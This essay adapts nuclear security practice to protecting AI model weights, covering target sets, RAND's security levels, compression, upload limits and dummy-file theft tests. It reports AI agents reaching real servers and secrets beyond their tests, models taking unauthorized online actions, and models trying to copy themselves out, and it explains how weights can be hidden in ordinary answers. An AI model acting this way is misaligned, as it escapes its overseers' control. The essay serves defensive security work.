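| Training cluster | The developer is still adjusting them | Training leaves behind checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model |
| Storage and backups | The developer may need to restore or deploy the model | Old backups may have weaker protection |
| Research machines | Staff fine-tune and study the model | Popular research tools often need full access to the weights |
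| Inference servers | They answer requests from customers and staff | There are many copies, readable in memory and often on rented hardware |
| Partners' sites | Another organization runs the model | The developer does not control the building or its staff |
| Laptops and forgotten folders | Someone made a convenient or temporary copy | The security team may not know about it |

Inference servers, which run the finished model, probably hold most of the readable copies. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights in these servers' memory, notes that developers have to spread the weights across rented accelerators (the chips that run AI models), shared data centres and distant locations. The same weights also stay in use for millions of requests, so a thief who fails can try again later.

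Stray copies are harder to count. RAND gives examples from other fields. Someone stole a laptop on which a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee kept personal data on 17.5 million people, and attackers got into Uber's user data through backups in a less secure environment. An AI researcher who copies a checkpoint to a spare server for a few hours' work can create the same problem.

The inventory also has to cover programs that can read the weights. RAND gives the example of harmless-looking code that returns one weight at a time. A user can run it repeatedly until it has returned every weight, so anyone who can use that code has, in effect, a readable copy.

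Owners can mark each copy of the weights so that they can tell which one a thief took. This doesn't prevent theft, but it can show them which part of the inventory needs better protection. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) hid a 128-bit label in one layer of a small model, enough to record when and where the owner made the copy. They could still read the label perfectly after some further training of the model, but they did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove it.

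### From every element to any copy

Guards at a reactor can win by protecting one element of a target set. A thief needs only one complete copy of a model's weights, so each readable copy is a target set with a single element, and the owner has to protect every copy.

Suppose attackers have a 20 per cent chance of destroying or stealing each element they target, and the attempts are independent. Saboteurs who must destroy three pumps succeed 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2³). A thief who tries for three readable copies and needs only one succeeds 49 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8³). A fourth pump would cut the saboteurs' chance to 0.16 per cent, but a fourth copy would raise the thief's to 59 per cent.

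Spare equipment makes a reactor harder to sabotage, but extra readable copies of a model's weights make them easier to steal. The owner still needs some spare copies in case of fire or disk failure, and because someone trying to delete the model would have to reach every copy. Tampering with the weights is a different harm and needs its own analysis.

The change also limits what the owner can leave undefended. The guards at the invented plant could abandon most of the equipment, but a developer can't abandon a research server that holds readable weights, however well it protects the other copies. RAND also warns that a forgotten copy can undo otherwise comprehensive security. It lists 38 methods of attack, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins, and cautions that strong defenses against one kind of attack don't make up for weak defenses against another.

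### Three encrypted copies and two clusters

Encryption gives the owner back some of the reactor's advantage, because an encrypted copy is useless without its key. Suppose a developer keeps three encrypted copies, C1, C2 and C3, all under one key, K. It also runs the model on two clusters of servers, M1 and M2, which hold readable weights in memory. If each letter means that the thief has obtained that item, a fault tree for theft looks like this:

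theft = K · (C1 + C2 + C3) + M1 + M2

Multiplying out the brackets gives five minimal target sets:

- {C1, K}
- {C2, K}
- {C3, K}
- {M1}
- {M2}

The smallest group the owner must hold is {K, M1, M2}. If the owner keeps those three, a thief who takes all the encrypted copies still can't run the model. If the owner lost K, it would have to hold everything else, {C1, C2, C3, M1, M2}.

With encryption, the developer therefore has to protect one small key instead of three large files. It could make a hundred more encrypted copies under K without adding to the group it must protect. A third cluster, M3, would add to the group, because a computer normally has to decrypt weights before it can calculate with them.

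A thief can also complete a set over several years. Someone who copies C1 today can keep it until K leaks. Changing the key on the owner's remaining copies does not help, because the stolen file still opens with the old key. The owner has to destroy every old key or protect it for as long as the stolen model would be worth having.

K therefore deserves more protection than a password in a file gets. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) calls for accelerators with a dedicated key store that the rest of the computer cannot read. The standard is a draft from a non-profit task force that includes engineers from leading AI developers. A thief who controlled the server could not then simply copy K and would have to attack the chip.

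### Protecting weights in use

The same idea can protect M1 and M2. In confidential computing, a chip decrypts data inside a protected area that the server's operating system and administrators cannot read. Before the owner sends it anything sensitive, the chip proves with a signed message that it is genuine and running approved software. Under the draft standard, the accelerator cuts off the server's access to its memory, decrypts the weights, does the calculation, and encrypts the data again before restoring access.

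A thief who took over M1 would then also need a way to defeat the chip's protection (H). If both clusters use the same chip, {M1} becomes {M1, H} and {M2} becomes {M2, H}. The owner can keep the weights safe by holding {K, H}, even if the thief controls both clusters.

Buying chips from different makers for the two clusters would not help, because the target sets would become {M1, H1} and {M2, H2}, and a flaw in either chip could be enough. Variety helps when the thief has to get through both products. For example, Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices from different suppliers, in series, on the links between sites.

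Owners can't yet rely fully on H. In 2024 the experts RAND consulted agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the right next step, but RAND judged it not ready for production use. In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in the chips on sale. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, memory isolation depends on a protected environment in the main processor, outside the accelerator. Chip makers also exclude physical attacks from the threats they design against, which matters when a cluster is in somebody else's building. Nor do current designs stop a thief from combining permitted operations to extract the weights. Crediting H too early is the same mistake as a nuclear licensee crediting an operator action that nobody could perform during a gun battle.

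### Splitting the weights and the key

Large models are too big for one accelerator, so developers already spread each running copy over many. A thief may then have to collect several pieces, which helps the owner less than one might expect. Suppose each cluster keeps the two halves of the model on separate servers: A1 and B1 in the first cluster, and A2 and B2 in the second. The halves are interchangeable, so there are four target sets:

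- {A1, B1}
- {A1, B2}
- {A2, B1}
- {A2, B2}

Holding one server in each cluster may not be enough. If the owner holds A1 and B2, the thief can still combine A2 with B1. The owner has to hold both servers with an A half or both with a B half. If the same software account controls all four servers, the split does not protect the weights from a thief who gets that account.

Brown and colleagues tested a way to stop a thief from combining pieces taken at different times. The owner regularly applies a mathematical rotation to some of the weights. This leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, but old and new pieces no longer match. A thief can, however, convert the pieces back to a common form. The researchers did this for one layer of a small model and recovered useful weights with only tens of training steps. Recovering a whole model was much harder, so the rotations might slow a thief down.

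Splitting a key works better, because one part can be useless alone. If the key is 1011, the owner can pick a random string, 0110, as part K1, and make K2 by flipping the key's digits wherever K1 has a 1, which gives 1101. Anyone with both parts can reverse the process, but either part alone is consistent with all 16 possible four-bit keys. If two employees hold one part each, the target set {C1, K} becomes {C1, K1, K2}, and a thief has to deceive, bribe or hack both employees.

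The draft standard requires two people to approve important operations on the weights, including at least one from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. It lets the developer enforce this with split keys or approval software. Split keys are stronger, because someone who takes control of approval software may be able to skip both approvals.

Neither method by itself protects the readable weights in M1 and M2. To protect them, Thiergart and colleagues propose "weight enclaves", isolated parts of the network that run only tested and signed code. Staff may not write and run code interactively inside an enclave, and at least two authorized people must be present in the rooms that house it.

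### One account that opens everything

Suppose the developer in the example has split its key and bought chips with confidential computing. It also has an administrator account, A, that can retrieve both parts of the key, read the storage system and approve new software for the clusters. Then {A} is also a target set, and a thief who takes over that account can ignore the others.

This is worse than the shared diesel room at the invented plant, because the account gives a thief a complete set in one step. The owner may never notice the problem if it lists files and keys without checking who can reach them.

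Such accounts often exist for ordinary reasons. Experts told RAND that some employees have "break glass" access, meaning emergency or administrative access to things such as all the encryption keys. These employees may work in the legal department or handle police requests, and RAND notes that some of these departments are less technically skilled and easier to attack. For the highest of its security levels, RAND recommends a policy that nobody can recover a lost key by another route.

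Under that policy, the owner could lose its own model if the people who hold the key lose the key. A reasonable compromise is to divide a recovery key among five people so that any three can rebuild it. A thief would have to get three of the five parts, and the owner could still rebuild the key after losing two.

If stored secrets include the passwords and keys that separate one element of a target set from another, an intruder who collects enough of them can complete the set without attacking any encryption. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026), AI agents from OpenAI ran code on 41 production servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also got into OpenAI's own systems and accessed hundreds of stored secrets. The incident does not show that anyone took weights.

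The intruder in that case was an AI system, so owners should include their own models when they ask who could reach each element. Thiergart and colleagues describe models that try to copy themselves out as a distinct kind of insider threat. Many of their measures against foreign states would also help against such models, but their first draft includes no measures designed specifically for this threat.

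An owner can find these shortcuts the way engineers map equipment to rooms. For every account, employee, AI agent and supplier, the owner lists the elements that someone in control of them could obtain. Any that would give that person a whole target set need less access or the same protection as the weights.

### RAND's five security levels

How strong these protections must be depends on the attacker. RAND describes five grades of attacker, each with a matching security level (SL), instead of a single design basis threat. RAND does not decide which level a developer needs.

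| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Examples of measures for copies and keys |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encrypted weights and a log of who opened them |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, with keys in a key management system |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A few centrally managed locations, and software that makes copying difficult |
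| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Confidential computing and hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network and no alternative way to recover keys |

The inventory changes most between SL2 and SL3. At SL2, staff may make copies that nobody tracks individually, if the company prevents or searches for copies that break its rules. At SL3, staff can't make extra copies for themselves, and several people, including a senior executive, must approve each full copy. RAND suggests that at most 20 people should be able to make copies and at most 50 should have direct access to weights on an isolated network. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at that level.

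The levels are informed judgements, based mainly on interviews with about 30 experts. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, and some wanted the number in the low tens. Those experts had a good case in target set terms, because each person with direct access is another route to a readable copy.

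There is little public evidence of which security levels developers have reached. In *Security*, a talk in May 2025, a leader of the task force behind the SL5 draft estimated that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4, but noted that companies do not state this publicly. If the estimate was right, many leading developers were not yet reliably protected against their own staff.

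That same month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, partly to make the weights harder to steal. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes these safeguards. Anthropic's "level 3" is separate from RAND's SL3. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve the protections.

For more dangerous models, such as ones that could replace the company's whole research staff, Anthropic recommends that the industry reach roughly RAND's SL4. It also recommends restrictions on every insider, including the chief executive, which would rule out an account like A. But Anthropic says it cannot commit to these recommendations unless other developers follow them too, whereas a nuclear licensee must meet the NRC's requirements regardless of what other licensees do.

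SL5 is further away. In 2024 RAND said it was not yet possible and would probably require help from government security agencies. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who also co-wrote the RAND report, proposes a national effort to get there, arguing that AI will make less well-funded attackers more dangerous as well.

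### What counts as a loss

The target sets in the example assume that the thief takes the whole model at full quality. Thieves may settle for less, so the owner has to decide how much they can take before it counts as a loss. For nuclear material, the NRC sets a threshold called the formula quantity. Model weights have no equivalent, and file size is a poor substitute because weights can be compressed.

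Brown and colleagues use the example of a model with 1.8 trillion parameters (individual weights), each stored in 16 bits, for a total of 3.6 terabytes. A thief willing to repair the model afterwards could take a much smaller file.

| Bits kept per parameter | Size of the file | Evidence that the model would still work |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3.6 terabytes | This is the original |
| 4 | 900 gigabytes | Developers already run some models this way |
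| 1.15 | About 260 gigabytes | A much smaller model lost 1.6 points on a knowledge test after retraining |
| 0.1 | About 23 gigabytes | A 70-billion-parameter model kept low numerical error, but nobody tested its abilities |

In the experiment behind the third row, the researchers compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters and then retrained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01 per cent of its original training data. It scored 54.9 per cent on the test, compared with 56.5 per cent before compression. A model that started from random weights and had the same retraining scored 25.6 per cent, about the same as guessing, so the compressed model's knowledge must have come from the compressed file.

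The result may not hold for every model. The score of a version with 7 billion parameters fell from 70.5 to 48.5 per cent at 1.52 bits, though that version received far less retraining. But the researchers found signs that larger models are easier to compress.

RAND recommended in 2024 that owners assume the useful size of their weights is at most a tenth of the size in memory, and preferably less. For the example model, a tenth is 360 gigabytes. If the 1.15-bit result carried over, a thief could take the whole model in even less. A limit in gigabytes therefore has to come down whenever compression improves, unlike a limit on uranium-235, because five kilograms is as useful to a bomb maker now as it was in 1991.

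If attackers steal only part of a model at a time, an exercise would have to record which weights they took as well as how many. Stealing the same quarter of a model twice still gives them only a quarter, whereas each theft of plutonium adds to the total.

Many models contain separate "experts", parts that run only for some inputs, and RAND warns that a thief with 25 per cent of the weights might obtain dangerous capabilities. RAND is not sure that 1 per cent would be useful. Brown and colleagues assume that an incomplete copy is worth far less than a full one, but they did not test how well a thief could replace the missing pieces. Until someone does, an owner who wants a single threshold for a successful theft should set it much closer to 1 per cent than to 25.

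Older checkpoints need a different measure, because a checkpoint can be complete and still be less capable than the finished model. A late checkpoint may be almost as capable, and a thief could finish the training. It may also lack the later training that teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests. The owner can test what each checkpoint can do and protect it like the finished model if it crosses the same danger threshold.

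The nearest equivalent to a formula quantity is probably a limit based on repair. The owner could count a theft as complete if the thief could turn the stolen material into a model above a stated capability level for less than, say, 1 per cent of the original training cost. Theft of the 1.5-billion-parameter model compressed to 1.15 bits would probably count as complete, because repairing that model took so little training. The owner's researchers could test other cases by damaging a copy and trying to repair it. They would have to repeat the tests as repair methods improve, and they might miss a technique that a thief knows.

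Even this definition leaves out distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers without needing its weights. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that, according to US agencies, six AI firms based in China used large-scale distillation campaigns to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Brown and colleagues note that distilled models usually perform much worse than the originals, but the original model's owner still loses some of its advantage.

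An owner could protect K, M1 and M2 perfectly and still suffer this loss, because the model's answers carry the information out to apparently ordinary customers. Developers therefore need a separate threat definition for distillation, just as the NRC has one for sabotage and another for theft.

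## Timelines and pass rules for model weights

Once a developer has decided how much stolen data counts as a loss, it can work out how long a thief would need to steal that much and how quickly staff would have to react. A thief who comes in over the network must break into the developer's systems, reach the weights in readable form, and send them to a computer outside the developer's control. The theft is complete when that amount has arrived. The developer may not notice, because it still has a copy of the weights and its service still works.

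### Denial, containment and recovery

Two of the Energy Department's three ways of stopping a nuclear theft have close counterparts for model weights. Denial means keeping intruders away from readable weights and from the keys that open encrypted ones. Containment means stopping intruders who have reached readable weights from getting enough of them out.

Recovery has hardly any counterpart for model weights. If police seize a server with a stolen model on it, they cannot prove that the thief kept no other copy. The developer can find out how the thief got in, and a hidden label may show which copy the thief took, but neither undoes the loss. A stolen model loses commercial value as newer models overtake it, but if it can help someone build a weapon, it will still be able to do so years later.

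Even if the owner recovers a stolen server or drive, the thief may have copied its contents first. The owner can be confident that it lost nothing only if the thief never had the key to the data, in which case denial had already protected the data.

### Limits on outgoing data as delay

Thieves can carry enough uranium for a bomb in a bag, so guards have only as long as it takes the thieves to run to the fence. Because model weights are large files, a developer can lengthen a thief's escape by limiting how fast data can leave its servers, much as a thicker vault door lengthens the break-in.

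A model with one trillion parameters at 8 bits each fills 1 terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Dividing that by the connection speed gives the shortest possible transfer time. Compressing the weights to 4 bits each halves that time. The last column follows RAND's advice to assume that transferring a tenth of the original size is enough.

| Speed of the connection | 1 terabyte (8 bits) | 500 gigabytes (4 bits) | 100 gigabytes (a tenth) |
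|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes | 7 minutes | 80 seconds |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | 11 hours | 2.2 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 46 days | 9 days |

Suppose the developer's staff need four hours from an alarm to cut the connection. At 100 megabits a second, the critical detection point is 18 hours into the full transfer, because a later alarm would leave them too little time. If the thief needs only 100 gigabytes, the transfer takes 2.2 hours, so the alarm has to come before it begins. At 1 megabit a second, the alarm could come about nine days into even this smaller transfer and still be early enough.

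These times assume a single connection. Ten connections, each with its own limit of 1 megabit a second, would let the full terabyte out in nine days instead of 93. A thief could also send data for an hour, stop for a week and start again. The limit therefore has to cover the combined data sent over a long period by all machines that can read the weights. Greenblatt (2024) proposed such a limit for inference servers in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. A low enough limit would prevent even attackers who completely controlled those servers from getting the weights out.

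To keep a thief below 100 gigabytes for a year, the developer would have to hold all outgoing data to about 25 kilobits a second, slower than a dial-up modem of the late 1990s. That allows 270 megabytes a day, or about 45 million words of plain text. A group of researchers using an isolated model could probably work within that limit. But if each user of a public service receives ten pages a day, the figure that Brown and colleagues assume, the cap would allow only about 9,000 users. Compressing the answers before they leave, which Greenblatt also suggests, might raise that number several times over, but not to millions.

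For larger services, Greenblatt falls back on the argument that attackers would still need to control a substantial share of the outgoing traffic. A service with a million of these users sends out 30 gigabytes of text a day. Attackers who could use 1 per cent of that would need 11 months to move 100 gigabytes.

Thiergart and colleagues put the cap at the edge of the isolated enclaves where staff train and study the most sensitive models, because it works best there. They want hardware to enforce it, so that it holds even if nobody notices the theft. The cap only works if the model is much larger than the output that has to leave the enclave, and they call for other controls where it is not. To use less of the allowed output, they suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers and sending out summaries instead of raw results.

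Under the cap, staff would have to carry any larger transfer between enclaves on encrypted drives. This might make it impractical to train one model across several sites, and the drives would give thieves something new to steal.

### How much time the limits buy

Brown and colleagues modelled a theft in which the attackers already control a server and hide the weights in the model's ordinary answers to customers. Compressing the weights cut the time needed from months to days. The kind of answer also made a large difference, because a service that sends images, voice or video gives a thief far more traffic to hide in than one that sends text. As a defence, the researchers trained a small model to resist compression, but this made its weights only 3 to 10 per cent harder to compress.

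In their model, the thief's chance of success is (1 − p)ᵀ, where p is the chance of detection each day and T is the number of days the transfer takes. If p is 1 per cent, a thief who takes 93 days to copy the full terabyte at 1 megabit a second succeeds 39 per cent of the time. Halving the file raises that to 63 per cent, and cutting it to a tenth raises it to 91 per cent, so a transfer limit that looked strong against the original file would then do very little.

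The real chance of detection varies, as Brown and colleagues acknowledge, because a thief in a hurry is easier to spot. The thief also has to compress the weights on the developer's servers, and the developer might notice the computing this takes. The compression tests also used only small models. The exact percentages are therefore unreliable, but the direction is clear. Slowing outgoing traffic helps mainly by giving the developer more days to detect the theft, so it needs to be paired with good detection unless the cap is low enough to prevent the theft by itself.

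Developers can also check the traffic they allow out. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg et al., 2025) proposes verifying a model's answers to limit how much stolen data an intruder could hide in them. It also recommends that every message leaving an inference server match an incoming request, so that an intruder inside the server cannot start a transfer alone. The intruder then needs outside accomplices or fake accounts, which identity checks on users make harder to get.

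### What developers say they use

Anthropic has said the most in public about limits of this kind. Its *Activating ASL3 Protections*, from May 2025, describes "preliminary" limits on outgoing bandwidth among more than 100 security controls. The company expected the limits eventually to be low enough that a thief would find it very hard to get the weights out before someone noticed, which implies that they were not yet that low. Setting them up was also useful because staff had to find out what data was leaving their systems and why.

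Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the company had also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. This restricts where data may go, but a developer also needs a bandwidth limit to restrict how much leaves, because a thief can abuse a permitted destination.

In a post quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*, OpenAI lists "egress controls" (controls on outgoing data) among its safeguards. The term could cover anything from a list of approved destinations to a hard cap on the amount of data sent. In August 2026, after an unreleased model reached outside systems during internal testing, OpenAI said it was tightening network access across its research systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

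The Anthropic announcements don't give a speed, a total or a response time, so nobody outside the company can tell whether its limits would delay a thief for minutes or months.

### Where the nuclear assumptions fail

A mock attack on a nuclear plant has a clear start. Attackers cross a fence, an alarm sounds, and timing begins for both sides. Intruders in a computer network try to look like employees, and the first alarm may come weeks after they arrive or never.

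Two incidents in 2026 show how long detection can take, although nobody stole weights in either. In one, contractors used a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models and went beyond their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, but the company contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In the other, Anthropic's models accessed real computer systems during tests that were supposed to be sealed off. US Representative Casar's office complained in a letter to the company that the earliest case went undetected for about three months.

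A nuclear exercise mostly measures the equivalent of the 90 minutes. At 1 megabit a second, a thief would get out less than a gigabyte in that time, but nearly the whole terabyte in three months. A test for weights therefore has to measure detection over long periods, and can't start timing at the first alarm.

No law fixes the attackers' strength either. RAND's grades of attacker, which describe an attack by its people and money, come closest. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on protecting models from secret tampering, uses three of them: about ten experienced people with up to $1 million, about a hundred people with up to $10 million for a year, and a thousand people with up to $1 billion over several years. A test plan would also have to specify which software flaws the attackers may use, because one flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about may help an intruder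 more than fifty extra people.

Unlike nuclear licensees, AI developers can currently choose which attackers to defend against. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy, as quoted in *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, covered criminal groups, corporate spies and ordinary employees but not sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state.

An attack on model weights also has no single site and no natural end. An intruder can spend months moving between a training cluster, a backup and a supplier's network, looking for the least protected copy. But the test can be better than a nuclear plant's, because a network security team can safely learn about it after it is over, while plant guards must know about an exercise beforehand for safety.

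The table shows what a test could use in place of the nuclear assumptions.

| | Covert intruder | Insider | Hardware thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clock starts at | First entry to the network, which the referees log secretly | The first step outside the person's normal work | Entry to the building, or interception of a shipment |
| The plan specifies | Team size, time, tools and permitted software flaws | Access rights and number of accomplices | Number of people, tools and inside help |
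| The test covers | Every system with readable weights or keys, including suppliers' | Everything the person can reach | One building or vehicle |
| It may last | Months | Months | Minutes for the raid, then weeks in a laboratory |
| Who knows in advance | A few senior people | A few senior people and the volunteer who plays the insider | The guards as well, for safety |

Hardware thieves need their own column because a network limit does not stop them. *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* notes that weights can leave a data centre through the internet connection or physically, for example on a hard drive. A raid to steal hardware resembles a theft exercise at a fuel factory, so a developer could borrow much of the nuclear method, including guards, alarms and delay times.

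A thief who carries out a server still has to read what is on it. Working memory soon loses its contents without power, and the drives should be encrypted. Thiergart and colleagues also call for accelerators that resist tampering and may erase their secrets when they detect it. So the referees should give the stolen equipment to specialists, who try to extract readable weights from it. If the specialists can't, the developer has protected its weights even though its guards lost the fight.

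The nuclear pattern doesn't fit insiders either, but for a different reason. An engineer who is allowed to open the weights has already passed every barrier, so there is no intrusion to detect. The developer has to notice a change in how the person uses that access, or make sure that one person's access is never enough to steal the weights. A limit on outgoing data also works against insiders, unless the insider can change the limit.

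### When removing the intruder counts as a pass

For model weights, finding an intruder and forcing them out counts as success only if it happens before the transfer is complete, though security teams often judge themselves by whether they removed the intruder at all. Removing a thief who already has enough data doesn't prevent the theft, just as shooting saboteurs who have already wrecked the last pump doesn't prevent the damage. Brown and colleagues use almost the same rule in their model, where an attack fails if the defender detects it before all the weights are out. This is slightly too generous to the defender, because data keeps leaving after detection until someone cuts the connection.

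The illustrative draft below adapts the outcome labels that the NRC put into effect in January 2026. No agency has proposed it. It assumes that the loss threshold for the one-terabyte model is 100 gigabytes and that the developer must protect the model for one year.

- **Effective:** the attackers carried out the approved plan, and the readable data they got out stayed below the threshold. Either the developer cut them off in time, or the referees calculated that its limits would have kept them below the threshold for the whole protection period.
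- **Ineffective:** the attackers got the threshold amount out, or would have done so within the protection period at the rate the referees measured. Nothing the developer does afterwards changes this result.
- **Indeterminate:** something unusual affected the result so much that the referees cannot tell whether the developer's normal defences would have worked.

Encrypted data counts as readable if the attackers also get the key. The total covers every route and every attempt during the test, but each piece of the model counts only once.

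The calculation about the protection period accounts for thefts that would outlast the test, a problem that does not arise in a gunfight. Suppose a test lasts five days and the attackers, undetected, send out data at 1 megabit a second throughout. They have 54 gigabytes when the referees stop the test, which is below the threshold, so a nuclear-style rule would pass the developer. But a real thief would carry on and finish four days later. If outgoing data were capped at 25 kilobits a second, the same attackers would have little more than 1 gigabyte after five days and would need a year to finish, so the developer would deserve to pass even though it had noticed nothing.

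Suppose a developer limits outbound data to 10 megabits a second, or 4.5 gigabytes an hour. A thief would need 22 hours to reach the threshold. The three cases below differ only in when and why the developer acts.

| Case | First alarm | Connection cut | Data out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm during the transfer | 6 hours | 10 hours | 45 gigabytes | Effective |
| Late alarm | 20 hours | 24 hours | 108 gigabytes | Ineffective |
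| Engineer tipped off about the test | None | 1 hour | 4.5 gigabytes | Indeterminate |

In the first two cases, the staff take four hours to respond and remove the intruder completely. A rule based on response time or on removal would rate them equally, even though the second developer has lost its model. In the third case, an engineer who has heard about the test from a colleague is watching the right server. This case has the smallest data loss in the table, but it doesn't show what would happen on an ordinary day.

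The referees should also record the margin, which is 12 hours in the first case. A real thief who stole 45 gigabytes would keep them and might need only 55 more in a second attack, so after a real partial theft the developer should lower the threshold for that model.

Testers could adopt the NRC's rules on repeating tests, including the rule that another attack follows every ineffective result. A government could also give credit for partial progress, or publish a description of the test without a verdict, but it would still need to know whether the threshold amount of weights got out.

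### Dummy files as proof

Testers can use a dummy file, rather than the real weights, to show that they could have stolen a model. The referees fill the file with random data, and the developer stores it in the same places as the real weights, under the same access rules and the same kind of encryption. The test team then tries to get it to a server that the referees run.

Random data works well as the dummy file because nobody can compress it. A thief can compress real weights, so a dummy as large as the full model would make theft look slower than it is. A 100-gigabyte dummy represents the compressed model at the loss threshold. With this dummy, the test team skips the work of compressing the weights, which might have exposed a real thief. The referees could therefore require the team to run a comparable calculation on the developer's machines first.

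The referees can easily check the result because they generate the file from a short secret number, which lets them recreate any part of it later. If the test team claims success but says that it deleted the copy or moved it elsewhere, the referees can ask for 50 small blocks chosen at random. A team with only 90 per cent of the file could produce all 50 only 0.5 per cent of the time (0.9⁵⁰). The receiving server also records when each piece arrived, so the referees know when the data passed the threshold. These checks and records are better evidence than a controller's ruling that a simulated explosive has destroyed a pump.

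A stored file of random numbers can't test every route an attacker might take. Much of the risk comes from readable weights in the memory of inference servers, and such a file can't answer customers' questions. To test that route, the developer could load an old or deliberately weak model with marked weights onto a few ordinary servers and send it artificial requests. The team would win by getting that model out, and little harm would follow if it actually leaked.

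The staff who watch for intruders must not be able to tell the dummy from the real weights, or they may guard the dummy more closely. But at least one trusted person must know which is which, because real thieves might strike during the test, and someone must be able to tell within minutes that an alarm has nothing to do with the test team.

### Proposals for government tests

Banerjee and Aarne make the most detailed proposal for government-led attacks on AI companies. They base it on Eligible Receiver 97, an exercise in which a US National Security Agency team attacked military networks with publicly available tools. The team showed that the defences were inadequate, and the findings led to the creation of the organisation that eventually became US Cyber Command.

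Under the plan, intelligence agency teams would try to break into AI companies' training data, computing clusters and development systems, while private specialists would separately try to corrupt models. The programme would start with one or two volunteers and add two or three companies in its second year. By the third year it could become compulsory for leading developers that hold large federal contracts or that the government designates as critical infrastructure. The exercises are meant to find openings for tampering, but an intruder who reaches a training cluster is also well placed to steal from it. The agencies could therefore add a dummy file for their teams to try to steal, at little extra cost.

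IFP's *Preventing AI Sleeper Agents* proposes a $250 million pilot that would include rigorous attacks on leading laboratories to find hidden tampering. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues deals directly with theft. It adopts a US government control that requires an organisation to test whether data can get out, but it lets the organisation decide how often to test and sets no pass rule. Nevo proposes a national programme to develop the defences themselves, including secure hardware, facilities and staff vetting.

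No government appears to have published a design basis threat for AI developers. RAND's grades could serve as a starting point, but a regulator would have to choose one and make it binding. Until it does, two developers could both pass their tests even if one faced much weaker attackers than the other.

Official testers already examine AI models for other dangers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests how well models can attack computer systems, and it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in 2026. A government can use the results to judge how dangerous a model's theft would be, but not how easily someone could steal it. Agencies may also have tested a developer's defences in secret.

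### Objections and replies

Cost is a serious objection at the top of the scale, since nobody will spend $1 billion and several years imitating the most capable states for one test. But testers can skip the expensive part by starting with the access that such an attacker would probably gain. Banerjee and Aarne suggest this approach for attempts to corrupt models, with the attackers starting with full access and knowledge of the defences and losing some of these advantages in each round. In a theft test, the team could start with control of one inference server and try to get the dummy file out. This would be a cheap way to test containment, but it wouldn't measure how hard the server was to reach. At the lower end of the scale, a $1 million attack is cheap compared with the $78 million that RAND cites for training GPT-4.

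A detailed report on a successful theft would help the next thief, so Banerjee and Aarne would classify the results and share anonymous lessons among the companies. Outsiders could not then tell whether a developer had repaired its defences, or whether the attack had been easy. War on the Rocks (2025) published a case for treating AI laboratories as strategic national assets, by a writer who has also written at length about the harms of excessive government secrecy. A government could limit those harms, without showing anyone how to break in, by publishing each year how many developers it tested, the attackers' grade and how many times they stole the dummy file.

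The tests could also cause damage, and events in 2026 make this a serious objection. Anthropic reported three cases in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests because an outside tester's environment was wrongly connected to the internet. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately allowed internet access, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions online. Anthropic now asks outside testers to seal the environment by default, check the seal before every evaluation, state what is off limits, and use a monitor that stops any run that breaks the rules.

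The last two of those rules would suit a theft test well, but a complete seal would not, because the test has to show whether data can leave. The referees could allow data to go only to their own server. Banerjee and Aarne would keep attempts to corrupt models on separate test equipment, since a damaged training run could cost millions, but they are not sure that such equipment is realistic enough. Copying a dummy file does not alter the real model, so a theft test can use the developer's working network with much less danger. The testers might still learn how to steal the real weights. The government would have to vet them as carefully as the staff who can open the weights, and the developer would have to close the route they used before anyone else heard about it.

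Qualified testers are scarce too. Banerjee and Aarne say that teams skilled at breaking into networks usually know little about machine learning, while specialists in attacking models may lack the skills of a state intelligence service. They would give each group its own exercise. A theft test depends less on people with both skills than a tampering test does, because a network team can steal a dummy file without understanding the model. It would need machine learning specialists mainly beforehand, to set the loss threshold.

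AI systems could take over some of the work. Anthropic already uses its own models to look for weaknesses in the sealed environments where it runs training and evaluations. That is a sensible way to find faults between tests. But if a government relied on the test, a developer that supplied the mock attackers would have the same conflict of interest as a nuclear plant that supplies its own.
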